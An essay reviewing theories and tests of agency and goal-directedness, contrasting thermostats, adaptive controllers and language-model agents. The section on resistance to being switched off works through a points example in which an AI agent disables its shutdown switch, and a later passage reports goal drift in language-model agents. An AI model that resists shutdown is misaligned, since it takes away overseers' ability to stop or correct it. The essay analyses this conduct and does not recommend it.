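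An agent must be fragile, and it must also adjust its exchange with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. Fragility alone would include a flame, which dies without fuel. A cell that takes in sugar passively has its needs met without making any such adjustment, while a bacterium that swims toward sugar meets the full definition. A critic can still ask why ceasing to exist should count as failure. The bacterium will die unless it swims, but this causal fact becomes a norm only if continued existence is already the standard.

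The definition does not require life, and it may include more systems than Barandiaran and colleagues intend. Suppose a thermostat in a mountain hut controls a heater and runs on a battery that stops working if it freezes. The thermostat needs the battery's power to switch on the heater, and the battery needs the heater's warmth to keep working. Each process sustains another and would stop without the rest, and the device keeps the loop going by responding to cold. A footnote in the paper suggests the reply that a part that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the whole, acts as an outside constraint on the system. The thermostat's thresholds fit that description, but some reflexes do too, and the paper leaves their status open.

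### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turn the link between information and survival into a measurement. They begin with a viability function V, which measures how far a system still exists. Their main choice is negative entropy,

V = Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium. If the probability is spread over a very large number of arrangements, the bacterium is therefore almost certainly dead.

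They then compare two versions of the future. In one, the system starts with whatever information it has about its environment. In the other, they scramble that information by breaking the correlation between system and environment, without changing how common each state of either is. The value of the information is

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled),

measured after a chosen time. The first three cases in the table are theirs, and the last two apply the same test to thermostats by scrambling the readings as they arrive.

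| Systems and timescale | Scrambling | Effect on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks, one year | Swap them between fields | Almost none |
| Hurricanes, one hour | Move them to other warm seas under cool air | Almost none |
| Birds that store food, one year | Move them to unfamiliar places | More die, because they cannot find their stores |
| Household thermostats, one year | Feed them readings from other houses | Almost none |
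| Hut thermostats, one winter | Feed them readings from other huts | More stop working |

Beyond fragility, the measure depends on whether a system needs information about its surroundings. A hurricane is fragile because it needs a constant supply of energy, but it does not need such information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulate an agent that looks for food in a row of five places. The agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is, moves toward it, and eats as soon as the food is at most one place away. An agent that does not eat in time enters a state of very high entropy that represents death. Since the food is equally likely to be in any of the five places, the agent starts with log₂ 5 (about 2.32) bits of information about the food's location.

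After full scrambling, the agent heads for a random place. With probability 0.6 the food is in one of the middle three places, and the agent eats at once. Otherwise the food is at one end, and the agent gets close enough only if its target is one of the two places on that side, which has probability 0.4. Its chance of eating is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76,

compared with certainty before. In terms of entropy, the information is worth about 22.1 bits after five steps.

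To survive, the agent only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or nearby, which have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. This takes about 1.37 bits, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call semantic information. The agent's other 0.95 bits of information could disappear without affecting its survival. Information can also have a negative value when a system uses it to its own harm, as in a variant where the agent moves away from food.

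### What survival means for a thermostat or a program

In its ordinary cycle, the two-threshold thermostat has no stored information of this kind to scramble. The room warms and cools at steady rates, so at a random moment its temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 19 and 21 °C, whether the heater is on or off. The switch position therefore carries no information about the temperature. The incoming readings do, but scrambling them harms the household and leaves the device intact. An artificial pancreas, which measures blood glucose and delivers insulin, is a similar case. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention it as a device whose observations matter to the survival of the person attached to it.

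Negative entropy can also give odd results for machines. If an observer describes the thermostat only by its switch, a working thermostat that is on a third of the time has an entropy of about 0.92 bits. One that is stuck off has an entropy of zero, so it scores as more viable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert recognise that a system can have low entropy and still be in the wrong states. As an alternative, they consider the probability that the system is in a specified set of viable states. For the hut thermostat, this could be the probability that it still works in spring. If that probability were 0.95 with its own readings and 0.60 with another hut's, the value of the readings would be 0.35.

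Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the scientist chooses the viability function, so their measure, which was meant to avoid goals imposed from outside, still depends on an observer's choice, much as the argument from reference frames would predict. They reply that a viability function, unlike a list of goals, applies to any physical system, and that it may be possible to derive one from a system's own dynamics.

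The choice is hardest for software, because a program might survive as a running process, a file that someone could run again, or any one of many copies. Suppose an engineer scrambles the messages that reach a spam filter, so that its decisions have nothing to do with the mail it is sorting. The process will still be running an hour later, but within a year the operators will probably have replaced it. The information in the messages therefore helps the filter survive over a year but not over an hour.

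A commercial language model is in the same position, because its owner would withdraw it if its answers stopped matching the questions. One could say that the model has information it needs to survive, or that the company is what maintains itself and the model is one of its parts. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest looking for the boundaries and timescales that give the largest values, and those might well be the company's.

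### Language models and the requirement of self-maintenance

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to language models such as ChatGPT. They find that the models fail on individuality because outside people and machines build and maintain them. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. The models also fail on norms, because nothing in them degrades when an answer is wrong and the error measure used in training comes from outside.

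Language models only partly meet the asymmetry criterion. A prompt starts the process, but each word the model writes becomes part of its next input, and memory, planning and tools give it more influence over what happens next. Barandiaran and Almendros call the resulting behaviour "purpose-structured" because it follows patterns learned from purposeful human writing, but they deny that the model has any concern for the outcome. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within objectives fixed in advance.

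Barandiaran and Almendros support their argument partly by claiming that a language model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. This claim is too strong, because models in the steering experiments described earlier occasionally restarted without being prompted. That does not undermine their main argument, since a system can detect an error without having any stake in correcting it.

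The view allows for artificial agents that are not alive. Barandiaran and Almendros describe people as networks of habits that last because people keep exercising them. Someone's identity as a philosopher, for example, can then set norms beyond staying alive. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces a path from the first self-maintaining cells to human autonomy. A language model's weights do not change with use, but a memory store around the model could work more like a set of habits.

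Self-sustaining loops are easy to make in software, however. Suppose an AI agent's memory contains two notes, each with an instruction to reread the other daily, and the memory store deletes any note that goes unread for a week. Each note keeps the other from being deleted. If one note also included an instruction to extend the deletion deadline before a long shutdown, the pair would regulate the conditions it depends on. Few people would call the two notes an agent, so anyone who grounds agency in self-maintenance has to say which self-maintaining networks count as agents.

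López-Díaz and Gershenson offer a stricter account that tries to combine the computational and self-production traditions. They require semantic closure, in which symbols help to build the machinery that interprets them. Genes, for instance, encode molecules that read genes. Agency begins when such a system also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in light of possible futures. A compiler translates source code into a runnable program. It can translate its own source code, so it comes close to semantic closure. But the loop is not fragile, because neither the source code nor the program decays if the translation stops. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat internal purpose as one test among several, and do not expect it to separate every organism from every possible machine.

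Another 2026 proposal replaces self-production with causal continuity. In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) writes about consciousness but first asks which physical process a claim about an AI system refers to. A candidate must be one continuing process that draws its own distinctions, is later constrained by having drawn them, and cannot pass the consequences to another process. In tests on several families of open-weight models, forced choices had lasting effects on the models' behaviour. But a copy of a model's altered state behaved exactly like the original when both received the same random numbers, and rebuilding the state in a new process also preserved the computation.

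By Khadangi's criterion, the rebuilt version fails to continue the original because of how the protocol replaced the process, not because the computation differs. If having a goal of one's own requires this kind of continuity, observing a system's behaviour will not reveal whether it has such a goal. Likewise, if an engineer replaces a thermostat with a new one whose switch is in the same position, the heating carries on as before.

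### Goals that come from outside

People also get many of their goals from outside, including hunger from evolution, manners from their parents, and tasks from employers. If an external origin disqualified a goal, people would have few goals of their own. Barandiaran and colleagues largely accept this. They allow that social norms can begin outside an individual, provided the individual adopts them and is affected by succeeding or failing at them. Their main objection to the thermostat is therefore that it has nothing at stake, rather than that somebody else chose 20 °C.

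A system may not need a stake to pursue a goal. A rescuer who enters a burning building risks their own survival to pursue one. A defender of the self-maintenance view can say that the rescuer is maintaining an identity as someone who helps others. But if any stable commitment can count as an identity, the defender will find it harder to explain why a machine's stable target doesn't count as one too.

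Functional accounts avoid this difficulty by asking what a system can do. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes five dimensions of agency: pursuing goals, starting one's own activity and learning from the world, affecting the world without help, planning, and acting for reasons. None of them requires self-maintenance. Dung argues against excluding artificial systems in advance because of their origin or material, since a theory that did so would have to deny agency to an AI system that matched a human in behaviour and function.

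Under Dung's minimal test, a system has a goal if its behaviour shows plasticity and persistence and if, as Dennett requires, attributing the goal helps to predict that behaviour. A thermostat is a borderline case. If it passes, it would score higher than a language model without added tools on two dimensions, because it starts its own activity and changes the physical world without supervision, and Dung holds that such a language model does neither. The thermostat scores nothing for planning or acting for reasons, and it does not learn. Scoring each dimension separately shows these differences between the two systems, which a single yes-or-no judgement about agency would not. Dung also thinks that real independence from outside control arguably requires a system to have goals of its own, though these need not serve its survival.

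Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, grounds norms in a system's history of learning or selection. A heart can fail at its function because of how hearts evolved, but a heart is not an agent, so agency requires more than such a history. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that an agent must have learned to respond to an internal state because that state is correlated with something in the environment. This excludes the thermostat, because its maker built in its response. Butlin objects that it includes AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that learned to label pictures but did not pursue any goal.

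Butlin adds that an agent must produce outputs because they contribute to success over a whole series of interactions. Reinforcement learning can bring this about. In Q-learning, a common method, the system estimates the long-run value Q of each action and corrects the estimate by a fraction of

R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, γ a discount on later rewards, s and a the present state and action, and s′ and a′ the next state and the best action there.

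Suppose a heating control receives a reward of −1 for heating at 6.30 a.m., because this uses fuel, and has already learned that a warm room at 7 is worth 10. With a discount of 0.9 and an initial estimate of zero for heating early, the correction to that estimate is based on −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8. The control therefore learns to heat early although the immediate reward is negative. By Butlin's standard it would seem to be a minimal agent, even though an engineer chose the rewards and the device loses nothing if the room stays cold.

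These two functional accounts give different weight to a system's history. Suppose someone built an exact duplicate of a trained network without training it. Butlin's requirement seems to deny the duplicate any goals. On Dung's account, it could still have goals in the minimal sense, which depend only on how it behaves. But it would not count as planning, because Dung counts sensitivity to the later benefits of an action only if the system has learned it. Butlin also reports Dennett's objection to Dretske that it is unclear why learning should matter when evolution or a designer could produce the same mechanism. One reply is that plants and thermostats would otherwise qualify. Butlin admits that this reply alone is unsatisfying, and accepts the learning requirement mainly in order to discuss other problems.

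### Resistance to being switched off

A trained goal can make a system resist being switched off even if the system does not care about its own survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that an agent given a goal from outside almost always has to keep existing to do well at it.

For example, suppose an AI agent earns 10 points for finishing a task, and there is an even chance that its operator will switch it off first. Disabling the switch loses the agent 1 point. An agent that leaves the switch alone earns 5 points on average, and one that disables it earns 9. If the designers also award 10 points whenever the operator switches the agent off, leaving the switch alone earns 10 points and disabling it still earns 9. An agent that only maximises points would then stop resisting, although shutdown would still end its activity.

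Imitation is another explanation. Language models learn from much human writing about death, and Khadangi notes that a model can produce a sentence about unease at being erased whether or not anything in it is uneasy. A much simpler device can resist shutdown without words or learning. For example, a thermostat with a backup battery keeps working when someone cuts the power, because its maker planned for power cuts.

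It is also unclear what the system would be protecting. Khadangi asks what "it" refers to in a claim that an AI fears it will be shut down, since the AI may have replicas and saved versions and may run on changing hardware. Switching off a program usually leaves its files intact, so someone can restart it later, whereas a bacterium whose metabolism has broken down has no such backup. Shutdown therefore threatens a program's survival only if survival means continuous running, or if the operator also deletes every copy.

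Researchers can vary the rewards to see whether an agent's resistance to shutdown serves a particular task. An agent that kept resisting when shutdown would help its task would have some further reason to stay on, but training could have supplied that reason too, for example by rewarding long periods of operation. For Barandiaran and colleagues, the decisive evidence would come from the system's organisation. Researchers would have to show that the system's activity sustains the processes that produce that activity, and that the system regulates itself as a whole to keep them going. The hut thermostat comes close to meeting even this standard, so whether it qualifies would depend on what "as a whole" requires.

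## Tests that a simple controller would fail

Machines that few people would call agents can have memory, an ability to recover from disturbances, and even an accurate self-model. A useful test must therefore distinguish an agent from the best simple controller that could imitate one. Experimenters can design such a test by fitting simple controllers to the system's behaviour, then looking for disturbances to which an agent would respond differently from those controllers.

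### Fitting the null models

Suppose a sealed box controls the heater in the room described earlier, and nobody knows whether the box contains a thermostat or a language model. An experimenter records the temperature and the heater's setting every minute for two weeks. They then fit several null models to the first week's data and check how well each predicts the second week's, because a null model with many parameters can fit chance patterns in a single week.

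Four null models cover most of the simple mechanisms in earlier sections: a fixed rule with one threshold, the same rule applied to a leaky average, a two-threshold switch, and an adaptive controller that can learn whether its output raises or lowers the temperature. The agent hypothesis has to be just as specific, because "the box is an agent" is too vague to predict anything. A testable version is "the box pursues a temperature near 20 °C, can read messages, and plans with a model of what the heater does."

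In ordinary weather, this agent and the best null model may behave identically. The table shows where their predictions differ.

| Disturbance | Fixed rule or leaky average | Two-threshold switch | Adaptive controller | Agent as described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the air at 20.5 °C after approaching from each side | Same setting both times | Different settings | Depends on its design | Depends on its plan |
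| Cross the heater's wires without warning | Never recovers | Never recovers | Errs, then recovers | Errs, then recovers |
| Send a message that the wires will cross at noon | Never recovers | Never recovers | Errs, then recovers | Right from the first action |
| Send the message, then clear the box's store before noon | Never recovers | Never recovers | Errs, then recovers | Errs, then recovers |

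Only the advance message separates the agent from the adaptive controller. Suppose the agent would act correctly at once in 80% of such trials and the adaptive controller, by luck, in 5%. One success would then multiply the odds in favour of the agent by 16. But a thermostat that reverses its rule whenever a message contains the word "cross" would also succeed, so a success would not favour the agent over that null model. The messages should therefore describe changes that need different responses, such as a heater at half power or a thermometer that reads 3 °C too high. Four successes would multiply the odds by 16⁴, or 65,536, if the trials are independent and no simple mechanism can handle all four changes.

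### Predicting what a removal will do

Clearing the store tests whether the message worked through memory. The experimenter should predict beforehand how large the loss will be and what will stay the same. The box should lose its head start at noon but still respond normally to a cold room.

The same approach works for a self-model. The thermostat that had to warm a room by 3 °C before 7 a.m. stored the rate at which its heater warms the room, 0.15 °C a minute, and the rate at which the room loses heat, 0.05 °C a minute. The net gain of 0.1 °C a minute gave a starting time of 6.30. If someone changes the stored heater rate to 0.075 but leaves the heater alone, the thermostat will expect a net gain of only 0.025 °C a minute and allow two hours for warming. It should start at 5 a.m. and, because the heater still works normally, finish at 5.30. If the starting time doesn't change, the thermostat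 is not using the stored rate. Changing an irrelevant number, such as the serial number, provides a control. Passing this test shows that a system uses a self-model, but a thermostat can do that too.

A simple part can also account for much of a complicated system's persistence. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that had to keep working until an outside program confirmed a required number of distinct items. On one kind of task, a controller that tracked progress succeeded 69% to 78% of the time and never submitted duplicates. On another, a controller that tracked unfinished work succeeded 25% to 50% of the time in settings where standard controllers completed nothing. A loop that compares a confirmed count with a target and continues until they match is a feedback controller. If the system stops persisting when that loop is removed, the language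 model alone was not responsible for the persistence.

### Grading by action, model and adaptation

Several researchers have proposed scales on which a thermostat would score low. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2025) starts from counterfactual adaptation and defines "functional agency" by three conditions. A system must generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The paper divides each condition into levels and rates five examples.

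| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reactive | None | None |
| Autonomous car | Stateful | Intervention | Contextual |
| Robotic gripper | Stateful | Intervention | Parametric |
| Language model | Stateful | Association | Contextual |
| Human | Epistemic | Counterfactual | Reflective |

Stateful systems act on a summary of their situation, while epistemic systems draw on flexible knowledge. An outcome model may capture only correlations, the effects of actions, or what would have happened otherwise. Adaptation can involve using recent context (contextual), changing the system's settings (parametric), or changing its whole strategy (reflective).

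These ratings rest on argument, not on tests of the five systems. The thermostat's reactive rating fits a device with one threshold, but a two-threshold thermostat also acts on its stored switch position, so it arguably belongs one level higher. It still has no outcome model and cannot adapt, and Miehling and colleagues exclude thermostats for the latter reason.

The scale is less useful for ruling out better controllers. The F-16 program that estimated the effects of its own control surfaces would match the gripper in every column and score higher than the language model in two. Nussbaum's controller adapts to a reversed effect without explicitly modelling it, so only the requirement for an outcome model excludes it.

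### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The observer chooses a goal and considers every level of success a system could have at it. For each level, the observer finds the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. The score measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's actions than random guessing does:

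MEG(π) = max over π* of E[Σ (log π*(d | o) − log(1/n))],

where π is the system's actual policy, π* one of the candidate policies, d an action, o what the system observes and n the number of possible actions. E is the average over the system's behaviour, and the sum covers all its decisions.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best candidate policy also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

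A one-threshold thermostat can reach that maximum. Suppose an experimenter puts it in rooms well above or below 20 °C, with the goal of moving the temperature toward 20 °C. The thermostat makes the right choice every time and scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse.

The two-threshold thermostat scores zero for the same goal in its ordinary cycle. It moves the room toward 20 °C for 30 minutes of each hour and away from it for the other 30, so the goal predicts its actions no better than guessing. If the goal is instead to stay between 19 and 21 °C over the next minute, only the two decisions at the thresholds matter. Both are correct, so the thermostat scores 1.39 out of a possible 41.6 for 60 decisions. The score therefore depends heavily on how the observer words the goal.

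With its wires crossed, the one-threshold thermostat makes the wrong choice every time but still scores 0.69. This is another limitation of the measure, which treats consistent failure and consistent success as equally strong evidence of a connection to the goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving worse-than-random policies a negative score. The thermostat would then score −0.69, while a system that adapted would eventually return to a positive score.

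In a simulated world with a cliff and gusts of wind, the goal-directedness score fell toward zero as the researchers made a policy more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. They warn that a low score may only mean that the observer chose the wrong variables. A high score can also mislead, because any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if its own actions can count as its goal. They therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes.

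*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds a practical objection. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, so the causal diagram contains a loop. The calculation then quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

### Training a classifier to recognise goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that would be easier to compute. They generate policies in several ways: at random, by finding a nearly optimal policy for a random reward, or by doing the same with a reward that only a few states provide. Their score is a ratio,

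G(π) = P(π | more goal-directed method) / P(π | less goal-directed method).

A classifier learns to tell which method produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier assigns the more goal-directed method a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

In a test on 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue to a policy's goal-directedness was whether it chose actions that left it in the same state. Policies that did so less often, and that could reach more states, tended to score as more goal-directed. This could count against a regulator, whose purpose may be to keep things as they are.

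Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model, on mathematics problems. Some versions received a training signal from every token, and others from one random token per sequence, as a rough counterpart of a reward that only a few states provide. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could also tell these two kinds apart in versions trained on a different set of problems. It placed versions trained on ten tokens between the two. The classifier may have detected how much training signal each version received rather than a goal. Matching the total amount of signal across versions would help distinguish these explanations.

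### Language-model agents under test

A system can fail at a task because it lacks an ability or because it does not use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ the result of acting at random, and R_c the result the model should achieve if it fully used its abilities. They estimate those abilities by testing each part of a task separately. For example, if random choices build a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's abilities would build one of 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17.1 cm, the score is 0.7.

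In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool whose errors were typically 10% of a block's height. There was no limit on the number of measurements. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though its output included a statement that it should probably take more measurements. No model clearly reached a score of 1 on the two tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Context length did not fully explain the shortfall, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

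The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. The formula also doesn't test for agency in general, because a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 21 °C uses every ability it has and would score 1 on that task.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with a search for internal maps. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to find its way to a goal in mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference to the model's performance, but a route-finding program would also pass that test.

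Adding a key gave a more distinctive result. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials. Given two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. A route-finding program that ignores keys would have no basis for preferring that route. The disturbance thus distinguished the model from the null model, but here the simple program would have pursued the stated goal more consistently.

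The researchers also trained a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map of the maze. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that some errors came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Chance could explain part of this, since one or two of the four possible moves are often right on any map. Scoring the same errors against maps from other mazes would provide a baseline. Altering the model's internal activity changed its actions only when the researchers altered all layers at once, so the evidence that the map guides its actions is weak.

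Long tasks can test whether an agent keeps its goal. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, found that all the language-model agents it tested drifted under adversarial pressure over long tasks, some more than 100,000 tokens long. It traced some of this drift to a growing tendency to copy patterns in the text. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents mostly kept to the goal of maximising a simulated hedge fund's profits, but they often drifted when given records of weaker agents drifting.

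Keeping a goal is not always an advantage. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which players fill fishing nets and can switch to a different net. GPT-5 chose as well as people did after switching, but it stuck with its current net for too long and filled fewer nets on average. A thermostat never abandons its target, so persistence alone should not count as evidence of agency. A better test would check whether a system gives up a goal when evidence suggests that another is more worthwhile.

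### What the checklists would admit

Some definitions of an agent proposed by companies and researchers would include a thermostat. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which a thermostat meets. Anthropic's definition requires a language model that directs its own processes and use of tools. This excludes the thermostat, but also a bacterium and any robot without a language model.

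*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets three minimum requirements for an agent. The system must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, as a thermostat does. It must keep some representation of the environment's state between interactions, a requirement that the two-threshold thermostat's switch position might barely satisfy. It must also pursue adaptable goals through multi-step planning, which a thermostat does not do. Bent considers a standard robot vacuum cleaner to pass because it navigates and returns to its charger, even though it does not improve with experience.

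Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires five elements for agency, each at least partly present. A thermostat has perception, its target temperature might count as intent, and a safety cut-out could count as a constraint. It also has feedback in the control engineer's sense, but Ferreira requires feedback that revises the other elements. The fifth element is an appraisal of what matters in the present situation. Ferreira holds that a thermostat has none, because its threshold is fixed and its response is wired in. A thermostat that let the room get colder before heating it when electricity was expensive would be a less clear case.

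The requirements that exclude the thermostat are the hardest to observe. It is easy to see that a heater warms a room, but deciding whether a device plans or appraises requires disturbance and removal tests like those described above.

### Four systems compared

The table applies five of the earlier criteria to four systems. Entries marked E rest mainly on experiment, and those marked A rest on argument, calculation or proof.

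| System | Memory | Recovery | Reversed effects | World model | Self-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-threshold thermostat | One bit (A) | Corrects the room's temperature but not a faulty sensor (A) | Fails (A) | Only a trivial one (A) | None (A) |
| Adaptive controller | Stored estimates or settings (E) | Landed an aircraft after the simulated loss of a control surface (E) | Handles a reversed sign (A) | Covers the effects of its own controls (E) | Yes, if the aircraft's body counts as part of the system (A) |
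| Frozen game-playing policy with no store | None beyond what the board shows (A) | Can play on from an altered position (A) | Fails if the rules reverse who wins (A) | Possible but not required (A) | None required (A) |
| Language-model agent with a store | Editing notes changed particular skills (E) | Sometimes restarts after going off topic (E) | Adapts in some tasks and not in others (E) | A coarse map whose use is uncertain (E) | Weak and uneven (E) |

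Neither the second row nor the last describes a single machine that passed every test. The second combines the F-16's controller with Nussbaum's, and the last combines several language models, some of which had no store.

The game-playing policy's world model is the least certain entry. Arghal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board that affected its predictions. However, that network was not trained to win, and representing the current position is easier than predicting the consequences of a move.

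A test that reverses the effects of a system's actions excludes the thermostat and the frozen game policy but not the adaptive controller. No column in the table clearly favours the language-model agent over the adaptive controller. If the two differ, they probably differ in the range of changes they can handle. An adaptive controller adjusts to kinds of change that its engineers anticipated, while a language-model agent can read about a change that nobody anticipated and might work out a response. A fair comparison would test both systems on the same long and varied list of changes, presented in a form that each can detect.

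### Passing or failing for the wrong reasons

Once a test is public, an engineer can build a device to pass it. Suppose a tester has a list of 100 changes, each needing a different response, and a device stores the right responses to 20 of them. If the tester always uses the same five changes, the engineer can include those among the 20. If the tester draws five at random after the device is finished, the chance that it stores the right responses to all five is about one in 4,900. Random selection gives less protection if many of the changes look different but have the same simple solution.

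Ordinary measures can also reward the wrong thing. Lassiter and Bent list a common navigation score that multiplies each success by the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled. A route-finding program with a good map would take the shortest route and score 1 every time. Everitt and colleagues considered counting repeated measurements as a sign of persistence, but found that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action. Making further measurements useless would help expose this, because a system trying to learn something should then stop.

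Capable systems can also fail these tests for reasons other than a lack of goal-directedness. Arghal and colleagues showed their model the whole maze because language-model agents, including leading ones, performed poorly when they could see only part of it. Such failures would have made it hard to tell whether the model lacked ability or goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues had to prompt models to consider that their first arrangement of the blocks might not be the best. They also note that training may have rewarded short answers, so a model that measures too little could be aiming for a short answer instead of building the tower.

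Before concluding that a system lacks a goal, an experimenter should check that it can do each part of the task separately, that it has understood the instructions, and that no other goal explains the result better. If the system could not have done the task regardless of its goals, its failure is not evidence about whether it has the goal in question.

### A threshold or a profile

An average score is a poor basis for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a rule that applies only to agents covers a given system. Ferreira scores each element as 0 if absent, ½ if partial and 1 if fully present. A generous scorer might give the thermostat 1 for perception, 1 for intent, ½ for constraint, ½ for feedback and 0 for appraisal, for an average of 0.6 over these five elements. A system with ½ for every element would average only 0.5, yet it would meet Ferreira's minimum and the thermostat would not.

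Bent uses both approaches, first setting minimum requirements for being an agent and then profiling agents on five dimensions. The robot vacuum cleaner reaches the middle level for autonomy and consistency over time, but only the lowest level for its goals and its interaction with the environment. Learning is its weakest dimension. Someone deciding whether to leave it unattended in a house would care about different dimensions from someone studying how machines learn.

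For research, the most informative profile would show the system's result on each disturbance beside that of the best null model. Even a recovery rate of 40% could be impressive if every simple controller stays near zero. Where a decision needs a threshold, the people making it should set the required margins before testing, based on how serious a mistake would be. A company deciding which systems to monitor closely might accept many false positives, while a scientist claiming to have built an agent should accept very few.
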